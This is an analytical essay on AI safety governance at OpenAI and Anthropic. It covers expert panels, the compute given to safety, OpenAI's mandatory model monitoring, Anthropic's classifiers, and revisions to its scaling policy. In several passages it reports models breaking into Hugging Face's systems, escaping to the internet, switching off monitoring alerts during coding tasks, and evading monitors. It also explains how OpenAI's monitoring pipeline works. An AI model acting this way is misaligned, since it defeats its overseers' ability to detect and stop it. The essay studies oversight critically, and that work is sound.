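People who build products often say that outside experts judge their products without understanding how they work. OpenAI made this complaint in October 2026, after Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens. Researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts, and experts reviewed the responses. According to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders produced only a handful of alerts to parents. The group rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk."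 OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

If OpenAI is right, the missing alerts are weak evidence of how the controls normally work. Its complaint would still not explain everything the experts found. They judged much of ChatGPT's crisis advice clinically sound, but many conversations that should have included a referral to professional help did not, and a referral does not obviously depend on whether a parent has linked an account. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving the testers accounts with every control confirmed as active and letting them rerun the same conversations. Since the company controls most of the information the experts lack, their lack of context is a much better reason to give them more information than to ignore them.

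The other complaint, from the experts' side, is that a company with a distinguished panel looks responsible whether or not it listens, so members may be lending their names to decisions they opposed. Axon's board members faced this problem and left. Hours after OpenAI formed its council, Altman announced a product of the kind the council was meant to discuss. The public learned of the council's opposition five months later, through a leak.

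Experts who disagree with a company have some reason to stay on its panel. The council's members could object to adult mode in January only because OpenAI had told them about it, and a month later they were able to help with the trusted contact feature. Publishing their advice would let them stay without appearing to endorse whatever the company does. If a panel can publish its advice within, say, thirty days of a launch, and the company has to publish a reply, readers can see whether the experts agreed. OpenAI's staff would speak somewhat less freely about unfinished plans in the meetings, but the panel could leave technical and commercial details out of what it publishes.

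Experts' authority to block a launch is harder to justify when it covers every question they might have views on. Altman defended adult mode by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world," and he was right to the extent that psychologists have no special standing to decide whether adults should be allowed to read smut. But psychologists do know what sexual conversations with a chatbot might do to a child, and whether an error rate of 12% is anywhere near acceptable. In October, OpenAI could have asked the council to set the highest error rate at which it would accept a launch, and agreed not to release the feature until an independent test measured a lower rate. The company would have kept the decision about adults, and its engineers would have had a target.

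## Safety as a fixed cost at OpenAI and Anthropic

A limit on how often ChatGPT mistakes a child for an adult helps only if somebody pays to measure the mistakes. Most safety checks also use computing power ("compute") that a company could use to train models or serve customers. Companies can decide in three ways how much compute to give to safety.

A company can allocate resources to safety by a leftover rule, which gives safety whatever the rest of the project doesn't use, or by a fixed share, which gives it a set percentage. It can also set a requirement, which makes safety a fixed cost because the company states what staff must check and pays whatever that costs.

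The three rules can look the same while a project is on schedule. Suppose the team building Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, has 1,000 units of compute for the quarter and plans to use 800 to build the model and 200 for safety. Then a bug forces the engineers to repeat 100 units of training.

| Rule | Compute for safety after the bug | What gives way | How a manager can still save time |
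|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover | 100 units | The safety work | Do nothing, because the cut happens by itself |
| Fixed share of 20% | 200 units | The launch date or another project | Count other work as safety, or promise the compute for later |
| Requirement of one unit of checks for every four of building | 225 units | The launch date or another project | Argue that the requirement doesn't cover this run |

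The leftover rule halves the safety work without anyone deciding to weaken it. A fixed share guarantees the safety team 200 units but doesn't control how they are used, so the team could spend them all on long-term research while nobody checks the repeated training. The requirement covers the repeated training too, but this adds 25 units and further delays a project that is already late, which is when managers will resent it most.

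### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem "over the next four years". The pledge was to the problem rather than to the team, which OpenAI called its main bet, and OpenAI expected many others to contribute.

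The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by that July and spread the promised 20 evenly, at five a year. If the company later had 500 units a year, five would still meet the pledge but would be only 1% of its compute.

The team apparently got much less compute than even a modest reading of the pledge implied. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One said nobody had told the team how the 20% would be calculated. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under that last reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

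In practice, the team received an ordinary allocation that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was involved in the decisions. OpenAI had announced a fixed share, but by this account its practice was much closer to a leftover rule.

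Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the directors fired Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. The team's share of chips wasn't really fixed if it depended on having a powerful advocate.

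OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The claim about the 20% pledge, however, relies on anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. That figure is second-hand and, like the pledge, its meaning depends heavily on which total it is a percentage of.

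OpenAI could best defend itself by arguing that alignment work by other teams also counted, which is a fair reading of its announcement. It would then need to say how much compute those teams had used, but it did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

### Mandatory monitoring in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI again used a figure of about 20%, but for a quite different purpose. During a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a new rule on monitoring models inside the company.

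The rule requires OpenAI to monitor models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, such as running code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, the company extended the monitoring to all other inference (running a model to produce output) that involves tools.

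Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is available. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

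OpenAI estimated the monitoring's compute use at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and said it varied substantially between workloads. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly points out that this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstated the figure by calling it "a fifth of the machine", since the percentage applies only to monitored inference.

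OpenAI's staff can verify the monitoring rule far more easily than they could have verified the 2023 pledge. They can look up whether the monitor was on during any training run. To check the pledge, someone would have needed the total compute OpenAI had secured and an agreed list of what counted as alignment work, and might have had to wait up to four years.

The rule also means that OpenAI no longer has to guess which runs are dangerous, though someone must still decide whether a model is as capable as Sol. The company used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web, it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do.

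Outsiders are in a weaker position because the 20% is OpenAI's own estimate, not a spending commitment. OpenAI promised to monitor certain work, and it would still be keeping that promise if the cost fell to 5%. It therefore can't be held to the 20%, although The Next Web called that the only number anyone could hold the company to. An auditor should ask which runs had a monitor and treat the cost as secondary.

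Auditors could answer both questions if companies kept the right records. Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log the type and chip-hours of every workload, with monitoring as a separate type. They designed this to verify an industry slowdown, and argued that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They thought extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, which would be precise enough to settle a dispute over whether a team had received 2% or 20% of the compute.

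Safety monitoring systems also need to be monitored. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system while working on coding tasks.

### What a manager gains by switching the monitor off

Suppose Heron's next training run uses 1,000 units of compute, including 600 for inference that the company must monitor. If monitoring requires 20% as much compute as that inference, it adds 120 units, or 12% of the original run. If the company has no spare capacity and does the work in sequence, a 100-day run would take 112 days.

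The delay depends on how much of the run is monitored inference. It would be four days with 200 units instead of 600, and twenty days with all 1,000.

A manager who switches the monitor off on the first day finishes the run 12 days sooner. Switching it off halfway through shortens the run by only six days, but the launch is closer by then and each day matters more.

The manager could also propose a compromise, as Heron's finance department did, and have the monitor read only one conversation in ten. If the monitor's work falls in proportion, it adds 12 units instead of 120, and the run takes about 101 days. The company saves nearly 11 of the 12 days that full monitoring would add, but nine-tenths of the conversations go unread.

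Real schedules are more flexible than this example. A company with spare chips can run the monitor alongside the training, spending more money instead of delaying the training. But the leading AI companies rarely seem to have idle chips. When OpenAI restricted some of its research in July and August 2026, its compute "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

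One incident at OpenAI caused a delay almost as long as those twelve days. A model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The halt followed an alert from OpenAI's monitors, which detected the escape within 15 minutes, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reported. A manager who looked only at the calendar could therefore blame monitoring for both the 11-day halt and the twelve-day delay.

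The person who can switch off a monitor should not also be responsible for the schedule. NASA's technical authority has separate funding for this reason. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not name anyone who could grant or refuse an exception to the monitoring rule.

### Making the check cheaper

A company can also reduce cost pressure by making the safety check cheaper. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that read messages to its model Claude and Claude's replies, and block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters use compute, and they lose the company goodwill when they refuse a harmless request.

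| Version | Extra compute | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | More than the 2025 version | About 44% of traffic on Claude's website |
| First practical version, 2025 | 23.7% | Up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of traffic flagged |

An earlier version of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) refused 44% of users' messages, too many for any company to sell the chatbot. The researchers lowered the refusal rate by giving the filters many more examples of harmless chemistry and resetting the thresholds at which they block a message. They also built the filters from a smaller model, which saved compute. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

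The compute figure was also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from the cost per token on a sample of real traffic, assuming an efficient implementation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next design, a filter that reads Claude's answer together with the question that prompted it. The first version used about 50% more compute than the previous generation. The researchers then added a filter that needed less compute to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to the first filter. Together with other improvements, this reduced the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

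The lightweight filter accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to process everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already calculates while writing its answer. The final system used less than one-fortieth of the computation of their first attempt.

Anthropic puts the extra compute for this version at about 1%. The published ratios support that figure, since increasing the original 23.7% by half and dividing by 40 gives roughly 0.9%. The comparison is approximate because the filters guarded different models. The refusal figures also measure slightly different things, since the 0.38 points were an increase in refusals and the 0.05% was the share of live traffic the new system flagged in a trial that ran in the background.

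If Heron's monitoring needed as little compute as this, it would add six units to the run instead of 120. The manager would save only about 14 hours by switching it off, too little to justify arguing with the safety team. But OpenAI's monitoring is unlikely to become that efficient soon, because its investigators may have to reconstruct what an agent did over many hours, while Anthropic's filters look for a narrow range of dangerous content in a conversation. OpenAI does use the same basic design, in which detectors that need little compute read everything and those that need more read only a little.

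Diario TI reported that OpenAI makes one deliberate exception to that economy. It sends a random 5% of the traffic its detectors did not flag to the next stage, because it is still assessing whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. An engineer looking for savings could very easily justify cutting this review, since the detectors had found nothing wrong with the traffic.

### Fixing the requirement instead of the sum

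Critics of a fixed share can point out that a team that must use 20% of a company's compute will find ways to use it, and its managers will have little reason to ask whether a method that uses less would work as well. The safety label is also easy to apply too broadly. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person, and a company could count much of that work as either safety or product development.

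Fixed spending can also keep an outdated check in use. If Anthropic had promised in 2025 to spend 23.7% extra on its filters permanently, it would now have to waste most of that money or break its promise. Its engineers would also have had no reason to develop the cheaper version.

Both objections are good, and a company can answer both by fixing the requirement and letting the amount spent on it change. When the company has to run the check, a team that wants its compute back must make the check more efficient. Anthropic's experience fits this argument, since Sharma and colleagues did their work to meet the company's own policy commitments. This one example doesn't show that the commitments caused the savings, because a company always has some reason to reduce its costs.

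A requirement has to specify how well the check must work, or a company could meet it with a monitor that covers every task but detects no problems. Monitoring can also become less effective without bad faith. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI could therefore run the same monitor on every task, at the same cost, and catch less.

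OpenAI moved towards such a standard in September 2026 with guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend a live monitor that catches a high proportion of bad actions and a priority alert that automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They don't set a level of spending. It would help to give a number for "high", such as the share of staged break-ins the monitor must catch before a run may start.

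Managers under commercial pressure tend to dispute a requirement's scope, because even if they can't cut the check, they can still argue that a particular run is exempt. So far, OpenAI has mostly widened the scope of its monitoring rule. When it released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all tool use in the customer version, "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure. By 18 November, monitoring covered most internal and external settings and every internal deployment with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also acknowledged there that its safety requirements slow releases.

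In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all the specified work on models at Sol's level or above. In late October, Diario TI reported that OpenAI monitored all such work only for models at least as capable as Astra, and "most" workloads for models it considers more capable than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The difference may be due to loose wording, or OpenAI may not have finished applying its own rule, or it may have quietly weakened the requirement from "all" to "most". An auditor should ask about this, and the logs would show which explanation is right.

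Long-term research is harder to write a requirement for than a monitor that must catch specified things, because nobody can say how much compute it will take to learn to control a system that doesn't exist yet. A reserved budget is probably the best rule for a team like Superalignment, despite the risk of waste. OpenAI could have promised the team a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, let Leike spend them without asking, and published the total every year. Even a much smaller promise of this kind would have been more useful to the team than 20% of an undefined amount.

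## Anthropic's pause commitment and how safety frameworks are revised

A company can weaken its protections while still meeting every safety requirement it has published, because it can rewrite the requirements. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework for catastrophic risks. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up or releasing new models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it withdrew that promise except in two narrow situations.

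### The promise in 2023

Anthropic built the original policy from if-then commitments, according to its post about the later rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as having enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet tell what such powerful models would need.

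Anthropic's pause commitment covered cases where a model was ready before its safeguards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies rewrite their safety frameworks, quotes the original commitment to pause scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

Suppose the company building Heron had made the same promise. In March, tests show that Heron could help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and the filters need four more months of work. The promise delays the launch until July, even if a competitor releases a similar model in April. Late filters would otherwise be mainly the safety team's problem, but now they hold up everyone who wants the launch, so managers have a reason to lend the safety team engineers. Anthropic called this a "forcing function,"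 and it is the best reason for a company to make such a promise.

The 2023 policy already had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic had also expected its board of directors to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, but dropped this plan in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out how the work is now divided.

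| Who | Role under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees resources, and proposes changes to the policy |
| Chief executive | Makes the final decision on risks and releases jointly with the officer, and also proposes changes to the policy |
| Board of directors | Approves changes to the policy and receives the risk decisions after the chief executive and officer have made them |
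| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors | Advises on changes to the policy, receives the same decisions, and can demand an external review |

Anthropic has no published rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The trustees are the most independent people involved, but they usually learn of a decision after it is final.

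### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models as a precaution. The safeguards included the Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with weapons, along with tighter security and controls on access. Anthropic was unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either.

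This is decent evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. The company spent money and inconvenienced customers over a danger it could not prove, and it says it developed the filters to comply with the policy. But the safeguards were ready when it needed them, so the episode did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model for months.

Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet that same month. From 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that someone making a weapon was more likely to get help by tricking the model past its filters than by stealing it, and that few employees were capable of the theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the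 month it first had to meet it, and should expect people to ask whether it did so because the standard was hard to meet.

### Requirements Anthropic missed

Anthropic had already disclosed, in October 2024, that it had fallen short of its own policy in four ways during the first year.

| What went wrong | Anthropic's explanation | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time produced better tests | Extended the interval to six months |
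| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests were stronger, and the old wording was ambiguous | Clarified the wording |
| Some tests lacked basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts | There was little risk of having seriously underestimated the models | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to show a sixfold safety margin for further scaling | Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence | Replaced the figure with a more general requirement |

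Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk to its models' safety, and it deserves credit for reporting even a three-day delay. It responded to three of the four lapses by editing the policy, and two of those edits loosened the requirement. Each edit had a sensible reason, since a careful test is worth more than a rushed one, but safety requirements usually erode through changes that each seem sensible.

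### How Anthropic withdrew the pause

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in two stages. Under version 2.0, published in October 2024, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels," and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's summary of the revision, where the company claimed to be maintaining its commitment.

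That claim was partly true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also contained a specific promise to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. So the 2024 revision kept a promise to pause, but it also gave the company an alternative that the people running the company could approve.

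Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general promise, and this time Anthropic explained the removal at length. The company also dropped its promises to pause during training and to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. The rewrite changed little for existing safeguards against help with biological weapons, because Anthropic still says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The change matters more at higher levels of capability, where nobody yet knows how to build adequate safeguards and a pause might therefore last a long time.

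Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, most recently in version 3.4. It still promises to delay in two situations, and in a third it promises only to try harder.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
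| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its expected rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that steady overall progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

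Suppose Heron reaches that level, its company cannot show that the risk is contained, and a careless competitor is two months behind. Because the company has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful, a policy like Anthropic's would contain no promise to delay. Commercial pressure would be strongest in this situation. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause anyway, as any company is without a policy, and it now says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table.

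### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company calls them ambitious but not "hard commitments." One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared it complete on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic also judged the result itself, but the comparison with outsiders' discoveries at least makes the claim somewhat concrete.

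Anthropic also committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. In them, it must estimate the overall danger from its models, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger, and disclose where its practice differed from its last report. Outside experts must review a report when it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. When Anthropic published version 3.0, none of its models required outside review, although it was running trials of the process.

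The most important addition applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead by relying heavily on the claim that competitors are just as dangerous. In that case, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees something close to blocking authority in the situation where the old pause commitment would have mattered most, which is more than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has.

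This power could be weaker than it looks for two reasons. The chief executive and the officer write the decision, so they presumably also judge whether the comparison played a major role in it. And Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so the trustees might be voting on a model that customers already have. The company could fix the second problem by requiring the trustees' approval before launch.

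### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the public faces the combined risk from all AI companies. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful company would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence laws. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

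The company also had practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments into acting, but its test results were too ambiguous to do so, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. According to a report Anthropic cited from the research organisation RAND, some of the security the company might need at higher levels is "currently not possible" for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, but it said that would betray the spirit of the policy. It was right to retreat from the promise honestly instead.

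The most direct criticism comes from reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety twice a year. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The reviewers called the industry-wide weakening of pause promises a "moving goalpost," and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." They warned that companies could all weaken their commitments together if each is allowed to do so when its competitors do.

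The dates make the charge against Anthropic look somewhat unfair, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their frameworks. OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards to a rival's in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began allowing comparisons with competitors to inform its releases that September. Anthropic followed in February 2026. Of the companies the reviewers named, only Meta loosened its framework after Anthropic did. In April 2026 it replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows their release if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic may have made that decision easier.

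The sequence of events still supports the broader criticism. Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. If companies copy each other's promises, they will probably copy the exceptions too. A company that cites its good influence on competitors as a reason to keep competing should also consider the harm its influence could do.

Another critic, thezvi, disputes the idea that a company must stay in front to do good. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* responds to a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not to the February rewrite. He argued that Anthropic's race to set a good example also speeds up everyone's race to build more powerful AI, and that a company can set the same example from second place. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a small loss of position as a disaster.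 It is less convincing for a pause of several years, after which Anthropic might have no models worth copying.

The argument about competitors is therefore strongest when a pause is long and weak when it is short. Anthropic has since acted as though it agrees. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no particular security or safety problem had caused it. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so it was an awkward time to disappoint investors.

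No promise required Anthropic to make this decision, which counts in favour of trusting the people now in charge. But the company chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong." A better policy would have kept a requirement for short delays. Anthropic could promise to hold any highly capable model for, say, 60 days while it tries to contain the risk, whatever its competitors are doing. A delay that short would not let the most careless developer take over the industry. Anthropic could then ask the trustees to approve any longer delay or a decision to go ahead.

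### Measuring what companies leave out

Most people learn about a revised policy from the company's announcement or list of changes, so it matters how complete these are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks. He then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company must disclose, or what must happen as a result. He ignored rewording that left the obligation unchanged. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

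| Category | Example | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Exactly that |
| Partly announced | Microsoft moved its discussion of possible improvements from every six months to at least every twelve | It was "adjusting the update cadence" |
| Silent | OpenAI dropped a promise to continue enabling external research and government access to its models | Nothing in its list of twelve changes |

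The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company fails to identify in its account. A partly announced change is a failure on the strict count but not on the lenient one.

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, announces 7, partly announces 7 and is silent about 6. Its strict rate, which includes the partly announced changes, is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Its lenient rate, which includes only the changes it was silent about, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The difference of 35 percentage points is the share of changes that were partly announced, where a reader knows roughly where to look but not what happened.

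The real figures are almost the same. Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account from the company, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The other four pairs all belonged to xAI, which had published no account.

Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework in more than 14,000 words, far more than any other explanation in the study, and openly discussed the loss of the pause commitment. But on the strict count, it did not mention 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not say that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

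The small revision that followed in April shows the value of a redline. Anthropic described its changes as "mostly clarificatory," but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline showed all five, but by a strict count two were missing from the written summaries. Laws in California and the European Union now require companies to explain revisions, and Zhu argues that companies should also have to list every material change. A redline would meet that duty automatically, with almost no effort.

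Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covers, so a model now had to exceed the most advanced ones, not just equal them, to be covered.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments and found that 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu also classified a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. If the 173 new commitments are included in the total, the original 75% falls to a little under half. Both ways of counting are valid, but neither can establish whether the changes were good overall. For example, a company that drops a promise to pause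 and adds a promise to publish reports has made one change in each direction, whether or not the trade was a good one.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies usually mentioned the subject of a changed commitment, whether they had weakened or strengthened it, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened it. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, it told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

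The main weakness of the study is that a language model did the first round of coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. Zhu wrote the rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. The checks all used versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, whose own policy was among those studied. The models' answers were consistent on whether a change was material, but much less so on whether a company had announced it. On the latter, two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

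The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is 49% if a whole section of a policy counts as announced whenever the company identifies any one change in it. The figures show that these accounts omit a great deal, but they are too imprecise to rank two companies that are ten points apart. Nobody has measured the rate in another industry, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusual.

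### Two sets of grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, including their research, record of harm and treatment of whistleblowers.

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
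|---|---|---|
| What they graded | The text of 12 frameworks | 9 companies in six areas |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and reason for each score | 37 indicators, which seven outside experts weighed as they saw fit |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) |
| Median | 18% | 0.88 (D-) |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

The low score of 34% depends heavily on the choice of standard. Aviation has had many decades to learn from its accidents, while AI companies published most of these documents within about two years. The more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A company could therefore triple the median score using only commitments that competitors have already made.

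Companies could improve most easily in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, because steps such as appointing an auditor require no scientific breakthrough. The best governance practices combined would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most had no senior executive in charge of risk. Reviewers for the Index found the same weakness in 2026 at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, where it is unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

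The agreement between the two counts for less because the Index used criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues worked. They also published before Anthropic's rewrite, so their score for Anthropic applies to an older policy with a stronger pause promise. The Index gave Anthropic's newer framework a B-, still the best of the nine, but urged the company to restore the stronger promise.

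Both depend on what companies choose to publish. The Index had survey answers from only five companies and could not verify them. Its marks also partly reflect its publisher's opinions, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still test its models carefully.

### Changing a promise and breaking one

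A company breaks a promise if it violates the policy in force at the time, but changes the promise if it replaces the policy first and then follows the new one. Anthropic broke a promise in 2024 by running tests late, although the delay was short and probably harmless. Its withdrawal of the pause commitment in 2026 mattered far more, even though it changed a promise rather than breaking one.

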